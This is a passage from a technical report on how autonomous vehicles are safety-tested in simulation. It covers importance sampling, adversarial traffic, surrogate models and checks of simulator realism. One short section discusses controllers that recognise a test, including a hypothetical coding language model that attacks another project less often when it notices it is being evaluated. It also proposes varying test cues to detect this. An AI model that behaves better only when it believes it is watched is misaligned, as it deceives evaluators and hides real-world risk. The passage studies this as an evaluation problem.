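| 0.3 | 152,000 | 2,270 |
| 0.5 | 114,000 | 6,010 |
| 1 (natural traffic) | 43.9 million | 141 million |

The team recommends 0.5 as a compromise between speed and protection against errors. With that value, testing the learned controller took 11 seconds on 500 processor cores, compared with 65 hours in natural traffic.

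For the learned controller, all three averages are far below the 23,200 tests of the main experiment, and they imply savings between 15,000-fold and 62,000-fold. The stopping rule may partly explain this spread. Testing stops when the margin of error reaches 30%, but that margin is calculated from the tests completed so far. If those tests happen not to include a heavily weighted crash, the estimate can look precise and testing can stop too early.

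The environment also produced crashes that developers could study. In one, the tested car moved left to avoid a vehicle cutting in, just as that vehicle moved back left. In another, it changed lanes to avoid one vehicle and collided with a second that was also cutting in.

### Learning when to intervene

A 25-kilometre commute would include about 100 altered choices at the rate of 6.5 per mile. With ε fixed at 0.5, a run in which all of them were harmless would have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, therefore trained a neural network to choose how strongly to intervene at each critical moment. It sets the probability of the adversarial manoeuvre, written a here, anywhere from 0.001 to 0.999. (They call this probability ε, although in the earlier study ε was the share of natural choices.)

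In the cut-in example, a = 0.01 gives a weight of 0.01 for cutting in and 1.01 for any other choice. The weights of a hundred harmless choices then multiply to only 2.7. The network can keep the value of a low during most critical moments and raise it where a crash is especially likely.

Feng and colleagues derived the training reward from the variance that they wanted to reduce:

r(x) = −c(x) × W(x) × W_b(x)

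Here c(x) is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 otherwise. W(x) is the run's weight under the network's current choices, and W_b(x) is its weight under the traffic that generates the training runs. The reward is zero for a run without a crash, while a crash brings a penalty that grows with both weights. The network's reward is therefore highest when the crashes that matter happen often and have small weights.

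Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with this reward because crashes are so rare. It adjusts the network after each step in proportion to how the run turned out, but in nearly all steps no vehicle could have caused a crash. Dense reinforcement learning discards those steps and trains only on critical states, where the choice of action affects the chance of a crash.

Discarding the other steps does not bias the training. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, and let ∇ stand for the rate of change as the network's parameters vary. If every action in a state leads to the same expected outcome v, the average adjustment is

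Σ π(a | s) × v × ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s) = v∇Σ π(a | s) = v∇1 = 0

Because the probabilities always add up to 1, steps from uncritical states contribute only noise. Feng and colleagues prove that removing these steps reduces the variance of the adjustments at least in proportion to the share removed, if the noise is about equally large in critical and uncritical states. They expect this condition to hold early in training, when the network's choices are still nearly random.

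The first test of the method was a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car and tried to make it crash. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes. In one crash, a vehicle cut in from the right and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle changed lanes into the space this created. The 28 steps in between were uncritical. Removing them connects the two critical moments directly, so the network can learn that the first manoeuvre made the second one dangerous.

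The main experiments estimated crash rates to within 30%:

| Simulated drive | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with the trained network | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| 4 km, three lanes | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100-fold |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |

For 400-metre drives, the trained network needed about as many tests as the 2021 method needed for its formula-based controller. The two studies used different traffic models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the main advance was in longer trips and more complicated roads. With a real car on two test tracks, the method reduced the testing needed by a factor of more than 100,000. Feng and colleagues had simplified the traffic model for those tests, so the larger figure does not mean that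 the method works better on a track.

The network must not be trained on runs generated by its own current choices. Feng and colleagues tried that approach, called on-policy reinforcement learning, for comparison. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the finished environment underestimated the tested car's crash rate. The network is penalized for every crash, so it can improve its reward by almost never producing the crashes that are hardest to measure. Once those crashes stop appearing in the training runs, nothing corrects the omission.

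Generating all training runs with a fixed a of 0.01 solved the problem. These runs still included crashes that the network would avoid producing, and the finished environment had the same crash rate as natural traffic. Choosing between the two versions by how often the car crashed during training would have led to the wrong choice.

### An open-source driver on simulated city streets

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results for Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving system that many researchers use. They tested it in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, on a route with traffic lights, an unprotected left turn and roundabouts. *TeraSim* (2025) describes the simulator, which can produce several improbable events in a row during one continuous drive.

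The test used the 2021 method, with a model of human driving as the surrogate. In the companion paper on methods, ε is a multiplier of 3,000 for adversarial manoeuvres rather than a share of natural choices. Each run was one lap and ended early if the car crashed. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan average one every 333,000 miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often.

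At that rate, about 10,000 miles of natural traffic would produce 30 crashes, so random testing would also have been feasible. The experiment is therefore not a demanding test of how much effort the method saves. The rate also excludes perception errors, because the software received other vehicles' exact positions instead of camera images.

The laps exposed three faults. The first occurred in a small roundabout. When an entering vehicle edged into its path, Autoware planned a new route around the vehicle, triggered an error and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in certain relative positions, so a short list of prepared scenes could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the problem, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

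The second fault caused several crashes. When Autoware had the right of way, it did not slow down for aggressive drivers who were clearly not going to stop, and reacted only once they entered its path. Liu and colleagues accept that the other drivers were in the wrong, but argue that the car should have been more cautious. Separate prepared tests point to the same weakness. Autoware collided in 46% of runs in which a vehicle merged into a roundabout ahead of it, even though the testers excluded cases where no human driver could have avoided a collision. Overall, it avoided every collision in only 6 of the 14 kinds of situation they tried.

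The third fault was that Autoware ignored traffic lights when predicting what other vehicles would do. While turning left on a green light, it stopped in the middle of the junction for a vehicle on the crossing road, even though that vehicle had a red light. Autoware's manual already listed this fault as a limitation.

The first and third faults left the car standing still in traffic without a crash, so a search that scored only collisions could have missed both. Liu and colleagues found them because each lap was a continuous drive through busy traffic that mostly behaved normally.

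### When the surrogate drives differently from the tested car

The method makes traffic adversarial only where the surrogate would be in danger. If the surrogate brakes earlier than the tested car, it may be safe in a situation where the tested car would crash. The program then leaves the traffic natural, and the crash stays as rare in simulation as it is on the road. Because every natural manoeuvre can still occur, the estimated crash rate is correct on average over infinitely many tests, but with any realistic number of tests it will usually be too low.

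In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested the Intelligent Driver Model in simulated overtaking. With a more conservative surrogate, the estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true rate. When they combined normal, aggressive and conservative surrogates in equal shares, the estimates were correct for all three controllers they tested.

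Equal shares are wasteful if the tested car resembles one surrogate much more than the others, so the team adjusts the shares α₁, α₂ and α₃ during a preliminary round of tests. A program learns Q(s, u), the tested car's chance of crashing after manoeuvre u in state s. It concentrates on manoeuvres for which the surrogates' predictions have been most wrong, and chooses the shares that minimise

Σ [Q(s, u) − α₁Q₁(s, u) − α₂Q₂(s, u) − α₃Q₃(s, u)]²

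where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the surrogates' predictions. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

| Tested controller | Tests in natural traffic | Equal shares | Adjusted shares | Reduction from adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 123 million | 4.46 million | 2.78 million | 38% |
| Same model, different settings | 70 million | 1.94 million | 1.52 million | 22% |
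| Neural network | 157 million | 5.74 million | 3.67 million | 36% |

The preliminary round took between 35,000 and 49,000 tests, far fewer than the adjustment saved. For the Intelligent Driver Model, which was also one of the surrogates, the program gave the matching surrogate a 95% share. The neural network's best match was a mix of 65% normal, 2% aggressive and 33% conservative.

A combination of surrogates can represent only weaknesses that at least one of them has. The team's proof that the learning works assumes that the surrogates together recognise every state that is critical for the tested car. This assumption is plausible for ordinary differences in driving style, such as how early a car brakes, but much less plausible for errors like Autoware's replanning error, which no standard traffic formula would reproduce.

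A surrogate that continues to learn from the tests could pick up such a weakness after seeing it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, start with a neural network that predicts failures from tests of a different controller. While testing the new one, they either retrain the network on the results or keep three such networks and adjust only their shares. Their experiments used simple simulated agents, not cars. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a predictor ranks failures above passes:

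| Task | Before testing | Retrained, 10,000 tests | Adjusted shares, 10,000 tests | Retrained, 150,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators catching prey | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Three agents moving to landmarks | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Two-legged walker | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Adjusting the shares did better with few tests because the program had only three numbers to estimate. But the experiment made that task unusually easy because one of the three networks had learned from the tested controller, and the program mainly had to find out which one. Someone testing an unfamiliar controller would have no such network. The retraining results are more relevant to that case, and they are mixed. Retraining produced a large gain for the agents moving to landmarks but a modest one for the walker, even after 150,000 tests.

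Retraining also depends on continuing to test environments that the predictor rates as safe. In the predator task, drawing 20% of the tests purely from the nominal distribution gave a final score of 0.156, compared with 0.127 when none were drawn that way. Without those draws, the program kept testing the kinds of failure it could already detect.

A tester can also correct for the surrogate after testing. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) estimates the difference between the crash rate and a quantity with a known average. If the two vary together from run to run, their difference varies little and can be measured with fewer runs. The method uses regression on the finished tests to find the best such quantity, separately for runs with different numbers of critical variables. This makes the estimate more precise, but it can't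 account for kinds of crashes that never appeared in the tests.

Surrogates are riskier when they replace tests than when they guide them. *SimFusion* (2026) compares against a method that accepts a surrogate's prediction without running the detailed simulator if the whole margin of error falls on one side of the pass/fail threshold. *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024), designed for cases where very few runs are possible, uses surrogates to choose a small fixed set of scenes that limits the largest possible error in the estimate. In importance sampling, a poor surrogate mostly increases the number of runs needed, because the weights correct for it. There is no such correction when a prediction replaces a test, so a fault that the surrogate doesn't reproduce can be recorded as a pass.

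He and colleagues train the network that scores risk for their robots on the tested controller's own successes and failures, without a stand-in. They collect new results after each round of improvement, for six rounds with the four-legged robot. Like any method that learns from the tested controller's failures, theirs has few failures to learn from when the controller is very reliable. The learned highway controller in the 2021 study crashed only about once in six million natural tests.

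## How the generated tests are validated

A failure rate calculated from simulated tests depends on three claims: that the environment model matches the world, that the sampling method recovers the right rate within that model, and that the real controller fails where the simulated one does. Each needs its own evidence. Suppose a tester puts the landing drone's failure rate at 0.000685:

| Claim | How it could be false | What would test it |
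|---|---|---|
| The environment model matches the world | Strong gusts are twice as common as the model assumes, so the true rate is 0.00118 | Weather records that the tester did not use to build the model |
| The sampling method recovers the right rate | The tests included too few moderate gusts | A very long random test in the same simulator |
| Simulated failures also happen in reality | The real rotors respond more slowly than the simulated ones | Flights of the real drone in similar gusts |

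If the gust frequencies are wrong, running more simulations only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

### Matching recorded crash rates

In the Mcity traffic simulation that Liu and colleagues used to test Autoware, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types was also similar to that in Ann Arbor, where the Mcity track is.

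The team tuned the simulation to produce this kind of agreement. Recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any crashes, so a model built from them may not crash at a realistic rate. Liu and colleagues therefore added human error. At each step, every simulated vehicle has a small chance of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a driver running a red light.

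A program then adjusts the probabilities of the different errors. Let Aₖᵢ be the contribution of error i to crashes of type k, and let Iᵢ be the factor by which the program multiplies that error's probability. The predicted frequency of crash type k is

R̂ₖ = Σᵢ AₖᵢIᵢ

The program chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that minimise the total difference from the real frequencies Rₖ:

Σₖ |R̂ₖ − Rₖ|

This calculation assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes, which is roughly true only for small changes. The team therefore reruns the simulation and repeats the calculation after each adjustment.

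Suppose that, per million simulated miles, ignoring the car ahead causes one rear-end crash and ignoring a car alongside causes one sideswipe. If the recorded rates are 1.5 and 0.7, the program multiplies the two error probabilities by 1.5 and 0.7. The simulated crash totals then match the recorded ones, even if the simulated drivers brake or swerve quite differently from real drivers just before impact.

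Liu and colleagues do not identify the crash records that supplied the targets. If they were the Michigan and Ann Arbor records used in the later comparison, as seems likely, the figure of 2.93 shows that the tuning worked and is not an independent prediction. A simulation needs a roughly correct crash rate to measure risk, but matching that rate is weak evidence that the simulated crashes unfold realistically. The team also reported traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights, but had no real data to compare them with.

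The statewide average may also be the wrong target. Mcity has six signalised intersections and three roundabouts in a small area. One busy Ann Arbor roundabout, with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan, has 1.21 crashes per 10,000 kilometres driven in it. That is about 195 per million miles, or 65 times the state average. If real drivers would crash more often than average on roads like Mcity's, the simulated drivers are too careful, and Autoware's estimated crash rate is probably too low.

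### Checking quantities that nobody tuned

A stricter check uses quantities that the tuning did not. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) does this for the same Ann Arbor roundabout. Its simulator, NeuralNDE, is a neural network trained on roadside recordings to predict the next movements of up to 32 vehicles together.

The network reproduced ordinary driving well, but its crash rate was several orders of magnitude too high. The team therefore added a filter that lets each predicted crash happen with a certain probability. Otherwise, a second network alters the vehicles' movements to prevent the crash, imitating a rule that pushes them apart as if by a repulsive force.

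The team set the filter in two stages. It first used a single acceptance probability for all crashes and updated it by

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate / simulated crash rate)

If a probability of 0.01 produced 5 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, for example, the next value would be 0.01 × 1.21/5 = 0.0024. The team then gave each crash type its own probability. If rear-end crashes made up 20% of simulated crashes but 40% of real ones, the team would double the probability for rear-end crashes.

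The finished simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with the real figure of 1.21. As with Mcity, the matches in crash rate and crash types result from the tuning. The simulator was not tuned to match crash severity, but this also agreed closely with police reports from 2016 to 2020. Two measures of near misses also agreed closely with real data: the distance between vehicles that came within 10 metres of each other, and the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it.

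These results are better evidence than the crash rate. The near misses are especially informative because the repulsion rule turns many predicted crashes into near misses, and a crude rule could easily have produced the wrong distances. Severity is less independent evidence because it depends partly on speeds, which the network learned from recordings, and on crash types, which the team tuned.

Yan and colleagues measured the differences with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

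D = √( ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² )

This score can be low even when the simulator gets the frequency of rare events wrong. Suppose that a dangerous manoeuvre happens once in a million real encounters but once in 100,000 simulated ones. If everything else matches, the distance is only 0.0015, although the simulator produces the manoeuvre ten times too often. The team compared only vehicles within 10 metres of each other, which makes such errors easier to see.

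The results also apply to only one roundabout. To show that the method could work on a larger road network, Yan and colleagues trained it on data from SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and treated its output as the truth. This shows that the method can imitate another simulator, but not that it can match a real network. They add that people may drive differently around an autonomous vehicle, which recordings of human traffic would not capture.

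### Agreement with brute-force simulation

A tester can check a sampling method by comparing its estimate with the result of a very large random test in the same simulator. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports this comparison for two highway controllers, and the weighted crash rates agreed with those in natural traffic.

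The meaning of "agreed" depends on how precise the two estimates are. The study measured precision by the relative half-width, which is half the width of the confidence interval divided by the estimate. For an interval with 90% confidence, this is

relative half-width = 1.645 × standard error / P̂

If the estimated crash rate is one per million tests, a relative half-width of 0.3 gives an interval from 0.7 to 1.3 crashes per million tests. In random testing, the relative half-width after m crashes is about 1.645/√m, so reaching 0.3 takes about 30 crashes and reaching 0.1 takes about 270.

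At 0.3, the comparison can detect only large errors. Each estimate has a standard error of about 18%, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 26%. A sampling method that always missed a quarter of the crashes would usually pass, but one that missed nine tenths of them would be very unlikely to pass.

Repeating the whole experiment can reveal intervals that look precise only because a heavily weighted crash has not yet appeared. The highway study ran ten repetitions for each setting. If the intervals are reliable, about nine of ten 90% intervals should contain the brute-force rate.

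The brute-force check is practical only for controllers that fail fairly often. The longer of the two highway checks ran 141 million tests and took 65 hours on 500 processor cores. Checking a controller that crashed once in a billion tests would take about 30 billion tests, or 19 months at the same speed. More detailed simulators are much slower. The Autoware tests took 936 hours for about 3,500 laps, so 141 million laps would take about 4,300 years.

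Testers therefore check the method on weaker controllers and assume that it also works for stronger ones. The proof that the weighted average is correct supports this assumption, but it does not establish how many tests a particular controller needs. A very reliable controller may fail only in ways that the surrogate does not predict, and the estimate converges most slowly for those failures. Testers can partly address this by comparing the method's estimate of the near-miss rate with a direct count, since near misses are common enough to count. A match would show that the method handles near misses correctly, though the controller's crashes might have different causes.

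### Small test sets drawn from real driving

Track tests are expensive, so a tester may be able to run only about a hundred. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 118 recorded scenes from a large American study of ordinary drivers, so they did not have to build a model of human behaviour.

The study covers 33 million miles of driving. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* describes how the team first drew about 300,000 random 15-second segments. The team removed those with missing data, unsuitable speeds or no vehicle within radar range, which left 55,920 ordinary segments, and then added 90 crashes. It described each segment and crash by 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the distance to the nearest vehicle.

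The selection has two aims. The chosen cases should differ from one another, so that they include unusual situations, and together they should represent ordinary driving in its real proportions. Both aims use a measure of similarity between two cases z and z′, such as

K(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2σ² )

This is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones, with σ setting how quickly it falls. To make the cases varied, the program keeps the average similarity between them low. It then gives each case a weight so that the weighted set resembles the full collection. The table compares the result with two other methods, and lower is better in both columns:

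| Method | Similarity among chosen cases | Mismatch with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| Uniform random choice | 0.391 | 0.006 |
| Minimum energy design, which favours unusual cases | 0.034 | 0.318 |

Of the 118 cases, 77 were among the 1% farthest from the centre of the collection. The weights correct for this in the same way as importance weights, by making an unusual case count for less. The estimated crash rate is

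rate = Γ × Σ λⱼIⱼ / Σ λⱼDⱼ

where λⱼ is the weight of case j, Iⱼ is 1 if the controller crashes in it and 0 otherwise, and Dⱼ is the distance driven. The factor Γ corrects mainly for crashes being much more common in the collection than on the road. Dividing by the human crash rate gives a score of 1 for a system as safe as a human driver.

Qian and colleagues show why the weights matter with two hypothetical systems that each crash in 5 of the 118 cases, so a simple count of crashes would rank them equally. The system that crashes in rare, bumpy scenes with few vehicles nearby scores 0.0001, while the one that crashes in common scenes scores about 13.9.

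As a check, the team scored the human drivers by counting the crashes they actually had in the 118 cases. The score should be 1, and it was 1.18, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 3.14. This is consistent with a correct method, but the interval is so wide that a method that doubled or halved every score would also have passed. The check is not independent either, because the same drivers' data supplied the cases and the weights.

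A larger difficulty is that one run of each case has to represent thousands of similar scenes. An average segment is about 167 metres long, and at the human crash rate a driver would crash in about one in 3.5 million of them. A controller that crashed at random in one segment in 10,000, about 350 times the human rate, would have almost a 99% chance of passing all 118 cases. The small set can expose a controller that reliably fails in some common type of scene, but it cannot show that failures scattered among ordinary scenes are rare.

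Liu and colleagues make a similar assumption in their separate test of basic driving skills. Their method assumes that a car that passes one case would also pass nearby cases, within a neighbourhood that is smaller for harder cases. For cut-ins, they set the probability of a hidden failure in that neighbourhood to zero, so 36 cases are enough for a stated confidence of 95%. Autoware's roundabout fault shows why this is risky. It appeared only when two vehicles were in particular relative positions, so passing a case a few metres away would not have revealed it.

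Some published scores do not relate the tests to real frequencies. Li and colleagues criticise the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving systems, for adding up failures from ordinary, difficult and unfair tests without saying how often each kind of situation occurs on the road. They cite an analysis in which 25 of 104 accidents generated this way were not the tested car's fault. For another generator, AV-Fuzzer, 151 of 192 accidents were not the tested car's fault.

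Repeated failures also distort the totals. A program called DoppelTest generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Li and colleagues report that only four of these were distinct, and that the other 48 differed from them only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive. Fixing one fault could therefore remove a large share of the accidents without improving road safety to a similar degree.

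### Testing real cars on a track

To find out whether simulated failures also happen to a real vehicle, a tester needs results for the same controller in both settings. Liu and colleagues made this comparison in only one of their two experiments on the Mcity track.

In the other, they tested a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software. A dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path in five cases, and a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk in another five. Each dummy rode on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over. The testers timed the platforms' movements using the Tesla's position and speed, but sent the car no information, so it had to detect the dummies with its own sensors.

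The Tesla passed all ten cases, which included at least one at each of three levels of difficulty in both situations. Five passes per situation are too few to measure reliability, because a car that failed 45% of such cases would have a 5% chance of passing five in a row. The result also doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate, because the team did not test the Tesla in simulation. In simulated versions of the two situations, Autoware collided in 56% of runs with the turning car and 79% of runs with the pedestrian.

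For the second experiment, the team installed Autoware in a real Lincoln MKZ and drove it around the route from the simulation. A computer simulated the surrounding traffic, tracking the car's position and moving the virtual vehicles in response. In one run, a virtual vehicle ran a red light. Autoware slowed the car, but the car still hit the virtual vehicle. The team observed several kinds of crash over multiple laps and describes them as consistent with the simulation.

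This is direct evidence that Autoware's planning failures also occur in a real car, with its delays and imperfect braking. The team did not report a crash rate from the track, so the results can be compared with the simulation by kind of failure but not by frequency. As in the simulation, the team bypassed the perception module, which finds other vehicles in sensor data. The Mcity equipment can add virtual vehicles to the car's camera images, which would allow a test of the whole system.

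In Hildebrandt and colleagues' tests, difficult routes increased the same drone's deviations by similar amounts in simulation and outdoors. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes a program called Surrealist that links the two settings by starting from a real flight. Surrealist adjusts a simulation until the simulation reproduces a flight from a drone's logs, then changes the scene to make it harder.

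The robot maker ANYbotics adapted the program for its four-legged ANYmal robot and evaluated it for six months. The tests revealed weaknesses that manual tests had missed, and the company now requires them before each software release. Reproducing a recorded run shows that the simulator is accurate near that run. The harder versions differ more from the recording, so it provides the least evidence for the most alarming failures.

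### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Zhao and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate. A tester chooses a tolerance ε and a small probability α, and accepts the simulator if

Pr( |P̂_sim − P̂_real| < ε ) > 1 − α

The two estimates differ because of sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the real tests, and bias in the simulator. More runs reduce the sampling errors, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

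In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 0.034. The tester sets ε at 0.02 and requires 95% confidence:

| Simulator | Runs | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is below 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 0.0225 | 83% |
| Original, with more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 0.0255 | 91% |
| Improved | 2,000 | 58 | 0.029 | Just over 95% |

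Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 road scenarios, which contribute about six times as much variance as the first 2,000 simulated ones. Running more simulations therefore cannot make up for a shortage of road tests.

The tester then runs the accepted simulator 50,000 times and gets a rate of 0.0283, with a 95% interval from 0.0269 to 0.0298. That interval covers only the sampling error within the simulator. The tolerance of 0.02 is more than half the measured rate, so the real rate could be well outside the interval. Zhao and colleagues say the tester still needs other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as the quality of its physical models.

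The test works poorly for rare failures. If a car fails once in 10,000 scenarios, 500 road tests have a 95% chance of containing no failures. A simulator in which the car never fails would then match the road results. The failure rates can also match when the faults differ, such as late braking in the simulator and bad steering on the road. Zhao and colleagues suggest treating the two types of simulator error differently, because a simulated failure that never happens in use may be tolerable, while a real hazard missing from the simulator could be catastrophic.

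### Learned simulators

Tests can bypass perception only when the controller has a separate module for it. Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images into driving commands, so testing them in simulation requires realistic images that change as the car moves. Liu and colleagues suggest adding tools such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, which generates video with learned world models. They also say world models might be able to simulate human driving over long periods, but that closing the gap with reality will require more research.

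Zhao and colleagues list three ways researchers compare synthetic data with real data, and all three can apply to generated video. One compares individual images, another compares the statistics of whole collections, and the third compares the tested system's behavior on real and synthetic versions of the same input.

The third is the most relevant to safety. Suppose a generated image has a million pixels and leaves out a distant pedestrian who should cover 1,000 of them. The image is 99.9% correct, but a car that would have braked now drives on. A tester can look for such errors by recreating recorded drives and checking whether the controller brakes and steers as it did with the original images. This works only for recorded situations, which seldom include the crashes of most interest.

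NeuralNDE's network imitated ordinary traffic accurately but got the crash rate wrong by orders of magnitude, so overall realism is not a reliable test of a simulator. Yan and colleagues could correct the crash rate because they had police records for that roundabout. A video simulator needs a similar correction for both how other drivers behave and how the scene looks, but police reports don't show how often a camera image would have misled a neural network.

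### Controllers that recognise a test

All these checks assume that a controller behaves the same way in a test as in use. A learned controller may not, because it can respond to any difference between the two that appears in its inputs. For example, if the drone's simulator starts every gust exactly on a whole second, a controller trained there could learn to brace at those moments and land more safely in simulated gusts than in real ones. This can happen without any intention to deceive, and testing in the same simulator would not reveal it.

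The same problem could arise with a language model that writes and runs code. Suppose a tester gives such a model a task in which it could attack another software project. A newer version attacks less often than the old one, but more of its outputs mention that the task looks like a test.

The lower attack rate could mean that the newer version is safer, that it behaves better when it recognises a test, or both. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it does not only partly separates these explanations, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A stronger check would vary the clues that reveal the test while keeping the task the same. If the attack rate rises as the clues disappear, the original test underestimated the risk in real use.

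## Rare conditions that the generated tests miss

A weighted estimate of the failure rate can agree with millions of random tests and still be much too low, because both methods use the same simulator and the same nominal distribution. Generated tests can miss a dangerous condition in at least six ways, and a long random test in the same simulator would expose only some of them:

| How the condition escapes | Example for the landing drone | Would random tests in the same simulator reveal it? |
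|---|---|---|
| The simulator has no variable for it | Ice builds up on the rotors | No |
| The data never contained it, so its modelled probability is zero | The weather records cover one summer and include no hail | No |
| Its probability is a guess from the tail of a fitted curve | Extreme gusts are twenty times as common as the curve implies | Yes, but much less often than in real use |
| The surrogate rates it as harmless | The failure predictor gives strong gusts no chance of causing a crash | Yes, with enough runs |
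| The search settles on another failure | Every search ends with an eastward gust, though westward ones are as dangerous | Yes, with enough runs |
| The tester's rule does not count the harm as a failure | The drone lands gently on the pad after passing a few centimetres from someone's head | No |

### Conditions outside the model

The Autoware tests at Mcity gave the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles, so no setting could make it react to a vehicle that was not there. Some simulators add perception errors, but *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) points out that some error models start from the objects already in the scene, so they can hide or misplace a real vehicle but cannot add one that does not exist. Real cameras can produce phantom obstacles. In one of the paper's examples, an insect landed on a car's rear camera,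 and the surround-view software displayed a giant fly blocking the way.

Nascimento and colleagues simulated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 8,695 times with correct perception and 9,661 times with one of six kinds of perception error. Phantom objects, missed vehicles, blind regions, delays and errors in the angle to other vehicles each significantly raised the odds of a collision. A tester whose error model cannot produce phantom objects would miss the collisions they cause, no matter how many tests it ran.

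Simulations of human drivers can also leave out variables. Liu and colleagues cite a study of American crashes that attributes 41% to recognition errors, 33% to decision errors, 11% to performance errors, and 7% to sleep and related causes. Their traffic simulation models all of these by having a driver ignore a nearby vehicle for a while, so it has no variable for a driver who sees the other car but misjudges its speed. The simulated crash rate still matches the real one because the team tuned it to match.

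A model may also include a variable but never give it the dangerous value. The Michigan highway model uses records from dry roads, so it gives a flooded lane zero probability. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop. A tester could add flooded lanes to the simulation by hand, which might reveal such a fault to the developers. But the estimated failure rate would not change, because p(x) is zero for flooded lanes, so any crash there would have an importance weight p(x)/q(x) of zero.

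Testers may also use records of human driving to judge which crashes are avoidable. In a 2025 version of their study, Liu and colleagues excluded cut-ins that would require harder braking than human drivers used in recorded cut-ins. A car may be able to brake harder than those drivers did, so the rule may discard some avoidable crashes as unavoidable.

Fitting a smooth curve to the records avoids zeros, but the probabilities of extreme values then depend on the choice of curve. Suppose that gust speeds average 7 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2. A normal curve and a logistic curve, both symmetrical and bell-shaped, fit the same average and spread:

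| Gust speed | Normal curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Above 11 m/s | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Above 15 m/s | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 1,400 |

In 1,000 weather records, the normal curve predicts 23 gusts above 11 metres per second and the logistic curve predicts 26, which is too close to tell the curves apart. Above 15 metres per second, the logistic curve predicts 22 times as many gusts as the normal curve. Even if the logistic curve is correct, there is about a 50% chance that the records contain no gust that strong. A tester who chose the normal curve would then have no warning that it understates extreme gusts, and running more simulated landings would not correct the error.

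### When the surrogate rules out strong gusts

An error in the surrogate can do as much damage as an error in the weather model. Suppose that the tester uses a failure predictor and the square-root rule to choose gusts for the drone. The predictor is exactly right about calm, moderate and extreme gusts, but it gives strong gusts no chance of causing a crash. These are the expected results of 24,000 landings:

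| Gusts | True chance of failure | Predicted chance | Landings | Crashes | Contribution to the estimate | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.001 | 0.001 | 23,185 | 23 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.000495 |
| Extreme | 1 | 1 | 815 | 815 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | – | – | 24,000 | 838 | 0.00019 | 0.000685 |

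The estimated failure rate is 0.00019, less than a third of the true rate. Its standard error is only 0.000019, so the tester would report a 95% interval from about 0.00015 to 0.00023. The true rate is 26 standard errors above the estimate. The standard error doesn't reflect this gap because it is calculated only from the spread of the weighted results, none of which comes from a strong gust. With 100 times as many landings, the interval would be ten times narrower but still centred near 0.00019.

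A predictor seldom gives a chance of exactly zero. If it rated the chance of a crash in strong gusts at one in a million, the square-root rule would assign 0.3% of the tests to strong gusts. The estimate would then be correct on average, but only about three of 1,000 landings would be in strong gusts, and there is an 85% chance that none of those would end in a crash. A single crash in strong gusts would add about 0.003 to the estimate, more than four times the true failure rate. Most testers would therefore report a rate that is much too low, and a few would report one much too high.

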